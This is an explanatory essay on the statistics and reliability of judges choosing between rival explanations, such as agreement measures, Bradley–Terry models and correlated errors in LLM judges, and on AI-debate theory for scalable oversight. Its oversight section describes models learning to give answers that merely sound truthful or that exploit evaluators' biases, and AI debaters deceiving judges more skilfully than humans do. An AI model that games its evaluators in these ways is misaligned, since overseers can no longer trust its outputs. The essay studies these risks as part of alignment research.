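# How people choose between competing explanations, and how reliable their choices are

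## What it means to choose between two explanations

People often have to choose between rival explanations of the same event. A doctor does this when two diseases fit a patient's symptoms, and a jury does it when the prosecution and defence explain the same evidence differently. In the simplest version of the task, a person, called the judge, reads two explanations and either picks the better one or says they cannot tell. Psychologists and statisticians have long studied such choices. AI researchers began studying them more recently, because several proposals for supervising AI systems end with a person making such a choice about a question they could not have answered alone.

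### A failed service

Suppose a booking website goes down at three in the morning. Engineers had installed a software update the evening before, and by breakfast everyone accepts that the update broke something. This is the current explanation, which stands unless a rival beats it. Then somebody proposes an alternative, that the server's disk filled up overnight and the service stopped because it could no longer write its records. The judge is the operations manager, who must either have the update undone or pay for more storage. The manager is not an engineer and cannot read the code, but can follow an argument about it.

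The comparison then runs as a loop:

1. The judge sees both explanations.
2. Critics speak. A critic is a person or an AI system that points out flaws in an explanation or proposes a rival to it. One critic notes that the site ran for seven hours after the update without trouble. Another answers that the disk was already 96 percent full last week, and nothing happened then.
3. The judge gives a verdict: the current explanation, the alternative, or undecided.
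4. If the alternative wins, it becomes the current explanation. If it loses, the current explanation stays.
5. If the judge is undecided, the current explanation stays for the time being and the search for another alternative begins (a faulty network switch, say).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described something close to this in *Of arguments and wagers*, a post on the website Arbital that dates from 2014, according to his comment on LessWrong (2020). Two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree, and Judy has less time and background knowledge than either. Whenever Alice makes a claim, Bob may offer a counterclaim that he thinks better represents the evidence, and they then argue about which version Judy should prefer. Judy therefore only has to compare a claim with the best replacement an opponent could find, rather than with the whole truth about the subject.

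In principle, pairwise choices can lead to the best option. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, use the example of choosing a holiday destination. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a debater who opens with one loses to an opponent who names a better one, so the only safe opening is the best destination. The loop finds better explanations in the same way, provided that the verdicts are right. One wrong verdict can eliminate the true explanation, which then returns only if somebody proposes it again. The verdicts must also be transitive. If the manager prefers the update to the disk, the disk to the network switch, and the network switch to the update, the loop never ends.

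People can be undecided between two explanations in more than one way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour. People could answer that one clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split and discarded the comparisons people said they could not make. Similarly, a manager who thinks that the disk and the update explain the outage about equally well has given the company information that a manager who did not follow the argument cannot give. A judge can also lean one way without much conviction, so in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked their judges for probabilities, such as 70 percent for one answer and 30 percent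 for the other.

### Consistency and accuracy

Calling people's choices between explanations "reliable" can mean that they are consistent or that they are accurate. Consistency is how far choices stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the day of the week, the order in which the explanations appear, or who is judging. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the explanation known to be correct.

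Suppose the manager habitually blames whatever changed last. The manager will then blame the update whether the outage is presented on Monday or Friday, and whether the disk or the update is mentioned first. The deputy, who learned the job from the manager, will agree every time. If the company had twenty outages last year, each within a day of an update but all caused by a full disk, the manager would be perfectly consistent and wrong every time, while flipping a coin would have got about ten right. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), warn that two people labelling data for research can likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong.

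Accuracy and agreement are still connected, because highly accurate judges must agree often, although judges who agree often may still be inaccurate. When two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they disagree in at most 20 percent of cases and so agree in at least 80 percent. In general, two judges with accuracy *a* agree at least 2*a* − 1 of the time. Agreement can therefore set an upper limit on accuracy even without an answer key. If two judges agree on only 60 percent of outages, at least one of them is right on no more than 80 percent.

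The kind of mistake the judges make also matters. If managers are merely careless, the company can ask five of them and take the majority answer. But if all five tend to blame the most recent change, asking more of them only makes the company surer of the wrong answer. This is systematic error, which judges make predictably and in the same direction. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists possible sources, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

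Consistency is easy to measure because researchers only have to ask again. To measure accuracy, they need to learn the right answer from another source, such as an engineer who later recovers the disk's error records. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell want to use human judges on questions for which nobody has the answer, but researchers who experimented with such questions could not tell a good verdict from a bad one. They therefore propose starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot. They add that the false answer must be plausible and that the judge must have some facts to check, because nobody can usefully argue about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. In the disk example, the manager might have a dashboard that shows how full the disk is. Every accuracy figure therefore comes from a question that somebody had already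 settled, and applying it to unsettled questions requires a further assumption.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Some agreement happens by chance. Two managers who each toss a fair coin to choose between "update" and "disk" will agree half the time. If they add "undecided" and choose among the three verdicts at random, they will agree a third of the time. So 60 percent agreement is close to chance with two verdicts but well above it with three.

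Chance-corrected measures take the luck out. Artstein and Poesio work through an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into two types, and the same numbers will do for two managers who judge 100 outages:

| | A blames the update | A blames the disk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B blames the update | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B blames the disk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The managers agree on 50 + 20 = 70 outages, a raw agreement of 0.70. Manager A blames the update 70 percent of the time and manager B 60 percent. Had they handed out verdicts at those rates without looking at the outages, both would have blamed the update in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of cases and the disk in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the judges actually reached:

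κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement. These managers disagree on 30 percent of outages, about two thirds of the 46 percent expected by chance, so their agreement is weaker than the raw figure of 70 percent suggests.

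Raw agreement is more misleading when both judges strongly favor the same explanation. If each manager blames the update 95 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.905, so a raw agreement of 90 percent is slightly below chance. For the manager and deputy who *always* blame the update, chance agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Plain accuracy has a similar weakness, because a judge who always blames the update will score well in any year when updates cause most of the outages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids plain accuracy for this reason and instead averages separate scores for correct and incorrect answers.

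Agreement measures define "chance" in different ways. Kappa uses each judge's own rate of blaming the update. Scott's pi pools the two rates, which gives 0.34 for the table above, and a measure that assumes each judge is equally likely to choose either explanation gives 0.40. Krippendorff's alpha, also common in agreement studies, uses the pooled rate and adds a correction for small samples. With more than two judges, researchers usually average over all the pairs. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish studies in which one observer assesses the same cases repeatedly from studies in which different observers assess them once each. The formulas are the same, but a manager who repeats all of last week's choices can still agree very little with a colleague.

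None of these corrections accounts for accuracy, because the table doesn't record what actually brought the site down. If both managers blamed the disk whenever the cause was a bad update, and the update whenever the cause was a full disk, their kappa would be 1 even though they were wrong every time.

### Why AI oversight needs such judges

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give numerical scores. They fitted a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then trained the AI system to behave in ways the model rated highly. The method suits tasks that people cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

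Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. AISI gives the example of judges who read a model's code and cannot tell whether it will run. The operations manager is in the same position with the outage. Methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly are called scalable oversight.

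Training a model on people's verdicts makes their systematic errors much more dangerous than their random ones. Careless verdicts mostly make what the model learns less precise, but a model can learn to take advantage of a consistent habit, such as blaming the last change. Michael and colleagues argue that if human raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their verdicts will produce models that merely sound truthful. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, also worry that a model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain flaws that exploit human biases.

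In an early Arbital essay, *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano stated the problem without involving AI. A user wants to make a decision in a field that demands background knowledge, unfamiliar abstractions and hard reasoning, but has little time and almost no understanding of the field. There are experts, but they care about neither the user nor the truth. Christiano's examples are finance professionals "helping" a consumer choose financial products and physicists "helping" an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The user controls only the experts' incentives, much as the designers of an AI system control its training. The aim is for the user to decide nearly as well as the experts would have if they had cared.

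His simplest scheme is to ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. The operations manager could hire two engineers who don't care whether the site comes back, and pay the one who is more persuasive. But this rewards persuasion, so it leads to the truth only if the truth is easier to make persuasive.

Christiano turned to human experts because the AI systems of the time made poor test subjects. The problem gets interesting when a system knows more than its user, and when it can communicate and has some idea of what the listener is thinking. Existing systems fell short on both counts, but humans do not. Experiments with humans are also easy to set up, since they need only a few experts, a judge from outside the field, a hard question, two to eight hours, and play money as an incentive.

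He was frank about where the analogy might break:

- AI systems may lack abilities that human experts have, including the ability to explain themselves. Experiments with people only test whether the listener can evaluate an explanation.
- The gap between an AI system and its user may be wider than the gap between expert and layperson, and the system's way of thinking far stranger. The strangeness worried Christiano more. By the time AI systems had a very large lead, he thought, human contributions to controlling them would probably no longer matter.
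- Human experts may "play nice" and keep to the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would pay, or they may simply be bad at deceiving people.

The last of these is the most troublesome because it biases the results in the judges' favor. A judge who sees through a half-hearted human liar might still be fooled by a well-trained AI. Irving and Askell, who also proposed experiments with people in place of AI debaters, raised a related concern about "tells" such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie. The original reason for using people is now weaker, since language models can argue in ordinary prose. Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as well as human debaters, and Elasky and colleagues used language models in every role, including judge.

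### Debate, consultancy and critics

Researchers have turned Christiano's situation into a few standard set-ups. One is debate, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Here, one engineer would argue for the update and the other for the disk. In the version by Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Unlike in the loop, neither answer starts out as the accepted one, so an undecided judge has no default answer.

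In consultancy, one advocate argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions the advocate. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also study open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The choice of version affects how fair the comparison with debate is. Elasky and colleagues object that consultancy is artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. Consultancy is also more familiar than debate because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in that situation.

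A critic can fault an answer without defending a rival one. Saunders and colleagues define the critic's task as pointing out a flaw in an answer to a given question. The AI critics in McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) also take in a question and an answer, and they attach written comments to passages they quote from the answer. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues run, the critic may even agree with the answer. The judge must also assess whether the criticism is any good. Even if the disk was 96 percent full last week, the manager still has to work out whether that counts against the disk explanation or only shows that the disk had a little room left.

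## Mathematical models of noisy comparisons

A judge who compares the same two explanations twice may choose differently the second time. The operations manager might blame the disk on Monday and the update on Friday without learning anything new in between. Statisticians model this by giving each explanation a fixed strength and treating each verdict as partly random, so that the judge usually, but not always, chooses the stronger explanation. They can then calculate how much a second or a ninth judge improves reliability, and how many verdicts it takes to distinguish a slight preference from chance.

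### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time somebody looks at it, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. He then chose a scale on which the impressions of each specimen follow a bell curve. If the two curves have centres S₁ and S₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and r is the correlation between the two impressions, then

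S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ comes from a table of the normal distribution. It is 0 if the judge picks the first specimen half the time, about 0.71 for 76 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens at once, which makes the correlation r positive, while a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative.

Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero and every standard deviation to one unit, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. A manager who picks the disk over the update 76 times in 100 therefore puts the disk one unit above the update.

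In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reached nearly the same predictions with a simpler formula. Each explanation *i* has a positive strength πᵢ, and the chance that the judge prefers *i* to *j* is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If the disk explanation has strength 2 and the update explanation has strength 1, the judge picks the disk with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 200 and 100 give the same probability. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits Ernst Zermelo with the same formula in a 1929 paper on chess. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews other arguments that lead to the formula and adds a new argument that it is the simplest model of its kind under plausible constraints.

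Both models place all the explanations on a single line, so the odds for two pairs can predict the odds for a third, and researchers can check that prediction. Suppose the manager prefers the disk to the update at odds of 2 to 1, and the update to a faulty network switch at the same odds. Bradley–Terry then predicts odds of 4 to 1 for the disk over the switch, or a probability of 80 percent, and Thurstone's Case V predicts about half a percentage point more. Ten explanations form 45 pairs, but either model can predict the choices for all of them from nine numbers.

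Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts about 116. Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but their fitted strengths of 0.23 and 0.14 imply that version 3 would win about 62 percent of the time. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits. When it didn't, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and the judges may have been reacting to that. This problem is probably more common with explanations than with food, since one explanation may be a single sentence and its rival a chain of six events.

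Pooling verdicts from different people can also hide disagreement between them. In an example from Bradley and Terry's original paper, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each taster's comparisons. The first taster chose the roast from diet 1 only once, and the second chose it seven times. Across both tasters, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which looks like indifference, although the tasters disagreed. Likewise, a panel of managers may split evenly even though none of them is undecided.

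In these models, an explanation's "strength" is whatever makes judges choose it. Thurstone states in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law are not proportions of correct judgements, because the law has no objective standard of correctness. So the 2/3 above is the chance of choosing the *better* explanation only if the explanation the manager tends to favour is in fact better. If the manager favours the update merely because it is familiar, and the other explanation is better, the same formula gives the chance of a mistake.

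### Ties and presentation order

Thurstone allowed no "equal" or "doubtful" verdicts. Bradley describes two extensions that do. In Davidson's, from 1970, the three possible verdicts have these probabilities:

P(i wins) = πᵢ / D

P(j wins) = πⱼ / D

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / D

where D = πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

The number ν sets how readily the judge declares a tie, and ν = 0 gives the original model. With strengths of 2 and 1 and ν = 1, the manager picks the disk 45 percent of the time, picks the update 23 percent and declares a tie 32 percent. The disk still wins twice as often as the update. Ties are most frequent when the strengths are equal, so a high rate of ties is evidence that two explanations are close in strength. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, the judge instead declares a tie whenever the difference is too small for the judge to notice. Bradley found that the two models give very similar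 results in practice.

Neither extension includes a response for the manager who did not follow the argument, and a researcher who records that response as a tie will conclude that the explanations are more evenly matched than they are.

A further extension accounts for the order of presentation by multiplying the strength of whichever explanation comes first by a constant. If coming first doubles an explanation's strength, the disk wins 80 percent of the time when the manager hears it first and 50 percent when the manager hears it second. The average is 65 percent, slightly below the 66.7 percent that the strengths alone would give. Experimenters usually show each order equally often to offset the order effect, but Bradley points out that this does not cancel it exactly.

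### Independent judges

If one manager picks the right explanation with probability 2/3, the company can ask three and follow the majority. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 8/27 + 12/27 = 20/27 ≈ 0.74

Five managers raise this to 79 percent and nine to 86 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are each better than chance and vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. If they are each worse than chance, it falls towards zero. Three managers who are each right only a third of the time reach the right majority decision in 7 cases out of 27, or 26 percent.

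Independence also connects agreement to accuracy. When one of two explanations is correct, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

so judges with 80 percent accuracy agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of the time. A company that has no answer key but sees its managers agree on 68 percent of outages can run the formula backwards and get 80 percent. It can also get 20 percent, because two judges who are usually wrong agree just as often, so the company has to assume that its managers beat a coin.

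With three judges one can even allow for different accuracies. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), worked this out for computer programs that classify text, but the algebra is the same for people. Write a₁₂ for the agreement rate between judges 1 and 2, and so on. Then

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

If the first manager agrees with the second on 74 percent of outages and with the third on 66 percent, and the second and third agree on 62 percent, their accuracies are estimated to be 90, 80 and 70 percent respectively. These estimates can be calculated without knowing what caused any of the outages, but they are valid only if the managers make their mistakes independently.

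### Shared errors

Platanios and colleagues also give the formula without that assumption. If e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both are wrong together, then

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Two managers who are each wrong 20 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of outages if their mistakes are independent, but on all of them if their mistakes always coincide. Two equally accurate managers who agree on 68 percent of outages could each be right anywhere from 16 to 84 percent of the time.

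Adding judges does not make it possible to work out their error rates from agreement rates alone. Three judges yield four agreement rates (one for each pair and one for all three), but there are seven unknown error rates, counting the joint ones. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as the data allow, and on two real data sets their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true rates. The method is more promising for programs that look at different features of a text than for managers who trained under the same boss, since the managers probably share more of their errors.

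Judges with no boss or prejudice in common can still make the same errors if some cases are misleading. Suppose half of all outages are plain and every manager gets them right. In the other half, a disk filled up shortly after a harmless update, and each manager, judging alone, has a 40 percent chance of identifying the disk as the cause. One manager is then right on 70 percent of outages. Two managers agree on 76 percent, from which the independence formula gives an accuracy of 86 percent. A majority of three is right on 67.6 percent, less often than one manager. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls towards 50 percent, because a large panel gets almost every misleading case wrong.

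Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used the same idea to predict the accuracy of panels of LLM judges, letting the chance of a correct verdict vary from question to question. They formed each panel by asking one model the same question several times. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, a small model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Predictions that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

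Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLM judges from seven developers three sets of 1,000 questions, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. To express how much the nine votes were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. However many judges one adds, the result stays below 1/φ.

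One of the three sets is close to the subject here because it tests reasoning to the best explanation by asking the judge to choose between two hypotheses. The correlation there was 0.328, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about three. The panel was right on 88.7 percent of questions, compared with 91.2 percent for the best single model and 96.3 percent expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracy. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panels and independent voting. On another set, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9 percent of those, whereas the expected error rate for independent judges was about 0.02 percent.

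Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison makes the humans look better than they are, because the answer key is the human majority's answer, so a mistake that most people share is not counted as a mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make different errors. The ceiling of 1/φ applies to any panel, whether its members are humans or models.

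### Comparisons, ratings and cycles

If judges scored each explanation out of 100, sorting the scores would rank the explanations without cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Christiano nevertheless prefers comparisons. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, he imagines rating an AI system's action between 0 and 1 and finds it very hard, because his opinion depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. To reward small improvements, the ratings have to respond to slight differences in quality while staying extremely consistent from one occasion to the next, and he sees a tension between these requirements. Any noise in the ratings also adds noise to the training. Asking a person which of two actions is better avoids much of this difficulty.

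Bradley puts the statistical efficiency of better-or-worse comparisons at 2/π of that of well-behaved numerical measurements, so comparisons need about 57 percent more data for the same precision. He says people use them because there is usually no scale for measuring taste or judgement. Explanations usually lack such a scale too.

The harder problem is that verdicts need not be transitive. Suppose the manager ranks three explanations of the outage on simplicity, coverage (how many of the facts it accounts for) and fit (how exactly it accounts for them), with 3 as the best mark, and prefers whichever explanation wins on more criteria:

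| | Simplicity | Coverage | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Disk | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Network switch | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The update beats the disk on simplicity and fit, the disk beats the switch on simplicity and coverage, and the switch beats the update on coverage and fit. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle that no set of Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce, because each explanation would have to be stronger than itself. The best-fitting model gives all three equal strength, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, even though the manager always makes the same choices.

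Chance can also produce cycles. A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Even when the three options have Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a cycle appears about 18 percent of the time. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, likewise treat cycles as natural among near-equal alternatives. In the four LLM judges they tested, cycles were rare overall but clustered on certain documents. Repeating the comparisons distinguishes the two kinds of cycle, because the manager's three-criteria cycle recurs every time and a cycle due to noise does not.

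Christiano handles stable cycles by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each secretly name an explanation, the judge compares the two explanations, and the winner takes one point from the loser. A player may choose at random, with any probabilities. The minimax equilibrium is the set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average.

For the circle above, let *u*, *d* and *s* be the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the update, the disk and the switch. An opponent who always names the update wins against the disk and loses to the switch, and so gains *d − s* on average. Always naming the disk gains *s − u*, and always naming the switch gains *u − d*. At equilibrium none of these gains can be positive, so *d ≤ s ≤ u ≤ d*. The three probabilities are therefore equal, and each explanation has probability 1/3, as in rock-paper-scissors.

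The shares change if some wins are clearer than others. Suppose that across many judges the update beats the disk by 90 to 10, the switch beats the update by 70 to 30, and the disk beats the switch by only 60 to 40. With these margins as the payoffs, the equilibrium shares are 1/7 for the update, 2/7 for the disk and 4/7 for the switch. The switch gets the largest share because its one defeat is narrow. Christiano thinks the equilibrium is fine for most purposes even when the judge only says which explanation is better and the margins are lost.

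Christiano shows that no rival reliably outperforms an explanation in the equilibrium, because for any replacement there is some plausible third option against which the original does better. He finds this basically good enough for an AI system's behaviour. The guarantee is modest, since it doesn't make any of the explanations true. If the manager always prefers the update to the other explanations, the equilibrium puts all its probability on the update, whatever brought the site down. The guarantee also covers only explanations that somebody has proposed. When the equilibrium mixes several explanations, the manager gets a lottery over them, which is an awkward basis for deciding whether to buy storage. Christiano calls the equilibrium the only possibly sensible solution, but adds that this doesn't make it sensible.

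Social choice theorists, who study how to combine votes, had described the same solution by 1965. AI researchers have since built training methods on it. Self-Play Preference Optimization, the method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), skips the usual step of fitting a single score to people's preferences. The AI system attempts a task several times, and the reward for each attempt depends on the share of the other attempts it beats. Nash learning from human feedback and direct Nash optimization are also methods for finding an equilibrium of the comparison game.

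The manager's circle arose from combining three criteria into one verdict, but the criteria can be judged separately. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) collects a separate comparison for each criterion and looks for a mixture of options that does acceptably on all of them against any rival. In its study of autonomous driving, people preferred this mixture overall to the minimax equilibrium computed from their overall verdicts. This is only one study, of driving styles, but it suggests asking the manager which explanation is simpler and which fits better before asking which is better overall.

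### How many verdicts are enough

Slight preferences take a surprising number of verdicts to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard approximation. If the true preference for one side is ½ + δ, the number of independent verdicts needed to tell it from an even split is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

where z₁ depends on how often one tolerates a false alarm and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting a preference that really exists. With the usual 5 percent rate of false alarms, z₁ is 1.96, and with 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84. A 55 percent preference has δ = 0.05, which gives 7.85 / 0.01, or about 785 verdicts. Halving the margin quadruples the number:

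| True preference | Verdicts needed (80% power) |
|---|---|
| 66.7% | 71 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 785 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

For 90 percent power, the 55 percent preference needs about 1,050.

Lee applied this to studies in which people compare the output of two AI models. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 votes that favoured one model or the other. Six of these pairs were closer than 60 to 40, and a typical close pair needed about 500 votes for 90 percent power. Close pairs were more common on BigCodeArena, even though people there could run the code and see what happened. On that site, 27 of 66 pairs were closer than 60 to 40, and a typical close pair needed nearly 1,400 votes. Lee concludes that when a study finds no preference, the usual reason may be too few verdicts, and that researchers should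 not take the result as proof that two models are equally good.

Lee discards ties because they do not point in either direction. Keeping only decisive verdicts maximizes the directional information in each, so the resulting numbers are a best case. Counting each tie as half a vote for both sides shrank the tenth-percentile margin in the Arena data from 13.3 to 10.5 percentage points, which raises the number of verdicts needed by about 60 percent. Ties are also most common among close pairs, where verdicts matter most. The median tie rate is 21 percent for those pairs, compared with 11 percent overall. At the 21 percent rate, a researcher has to ask for about 1,000 verdicts to collect 785 decisive ones.

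Whether to leave out ties depends on the question. Bradley cites a 1952 proof that leaving them out gives the most powerful test of whether two items differ, but adds that a company estimating its market share cannot ignore customers who have no preference between products. The operations manager's situation is closer to the second case. In the loop, an undecided verdict sets off the search for another explanation, so discarding it would remove a result that the manager's company needs to act on.

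All these numbers are for independent verdicts, and correlated errors limit the number of effective votes here too. If the errors of any two judges had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of verdicts could be worth more than 1,000 independent ones, which is fewer than the 1,050 needed to detect a 55 percent preference with 90 percent power. Lee found no such correlation in the Arena data, where almost every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different question. Errors are more likely to be correlated when a company asks a thousand employees about the same outage, because one misleading fact can sway them all.

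## What the theory of AI debate assumes about the human judge

Statistical models of comparison take the judge's accuracy as given, whereas theorists of AI debate try to design rules that help a judge pick the right answer to a question they could not have answered alone. Under these rules, the debaters do the hard work and leave the judge one small question to decide. The theorists' proofs assume that the judge decides it correctly. Much of the work since 2018 is about what happens if the judge gets it wrong, or if the debate never narrows to such a small question.

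### The debate game

In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, the debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Each tries only to win. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing", reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debates are meant to make the opening answers honest, so that after training the system can skip the exchange and just give its answer.

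In the holiday example, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, even if it is better than both, because that would concede she had no answer to Bali.

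The complete case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

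In the outage, suppose Alice says the disk filled up and Bob says it didn't. The server wrote and deleted millions of records that night, far too many for the manager to read. Alice and Bob agree on how much space was free at midnight, but Alice says none was free at three o'clock and Bob says 40 gigabytes were. Alice must then state how much was free at 1:30. If her figure for three o'clock is false, her account goes wrong either before or after 1:30, and Bob picks the half where he thinks it does. She gives a figure for the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and after 14 rounds they are arguing about a single second. Alice says a backup program wrote a two-gigabyte file in that second, and Bob says it wrote nothing. The manager checks whether the file is there.

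That settles whether the disk was full. Bob could instead have attacked the claim that a full disk would have stopped the service, which doesn't divide as neatly into halves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument of this looser kind about a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes what some borrowed code does at one step, and the author cites its documentation. The reviewer then says that the live system runs a different version of that code from the documented one. A judge can check the version number without understanding the program.

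### What the complexity result proves

To prove results about the game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat this as the rough boundary of what is practical.

On its own, H can answer only the questions in the class called P. If an AI system hands it a proposed solution to check, it can deal with the larger class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as large sudokus. Now let Alice make a statement *x* and Bob reply with *y*. Alice can win if

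∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, if she can say something about the question *q* such that H sides with her whatever Bob replies. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every" and, as far as anybody knows, brings harder questions within reach. If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This is the class of all questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting collections far too large to list.

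For example, suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits it the same way. After 20 splits, she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, and the human judge, H, tests that number. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

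The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. For human judges, they rely on a different premise, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The prime game is designed so that this holds, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Ordinary prose doesn't have this structure, so a liar can put the error anywhere. Irving and colleagues left the premise to be tested by experiment. The experiment in their 2018 paper didn't test it on people, because the judge was a simple image classifier.

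### The human debates at OpenAI

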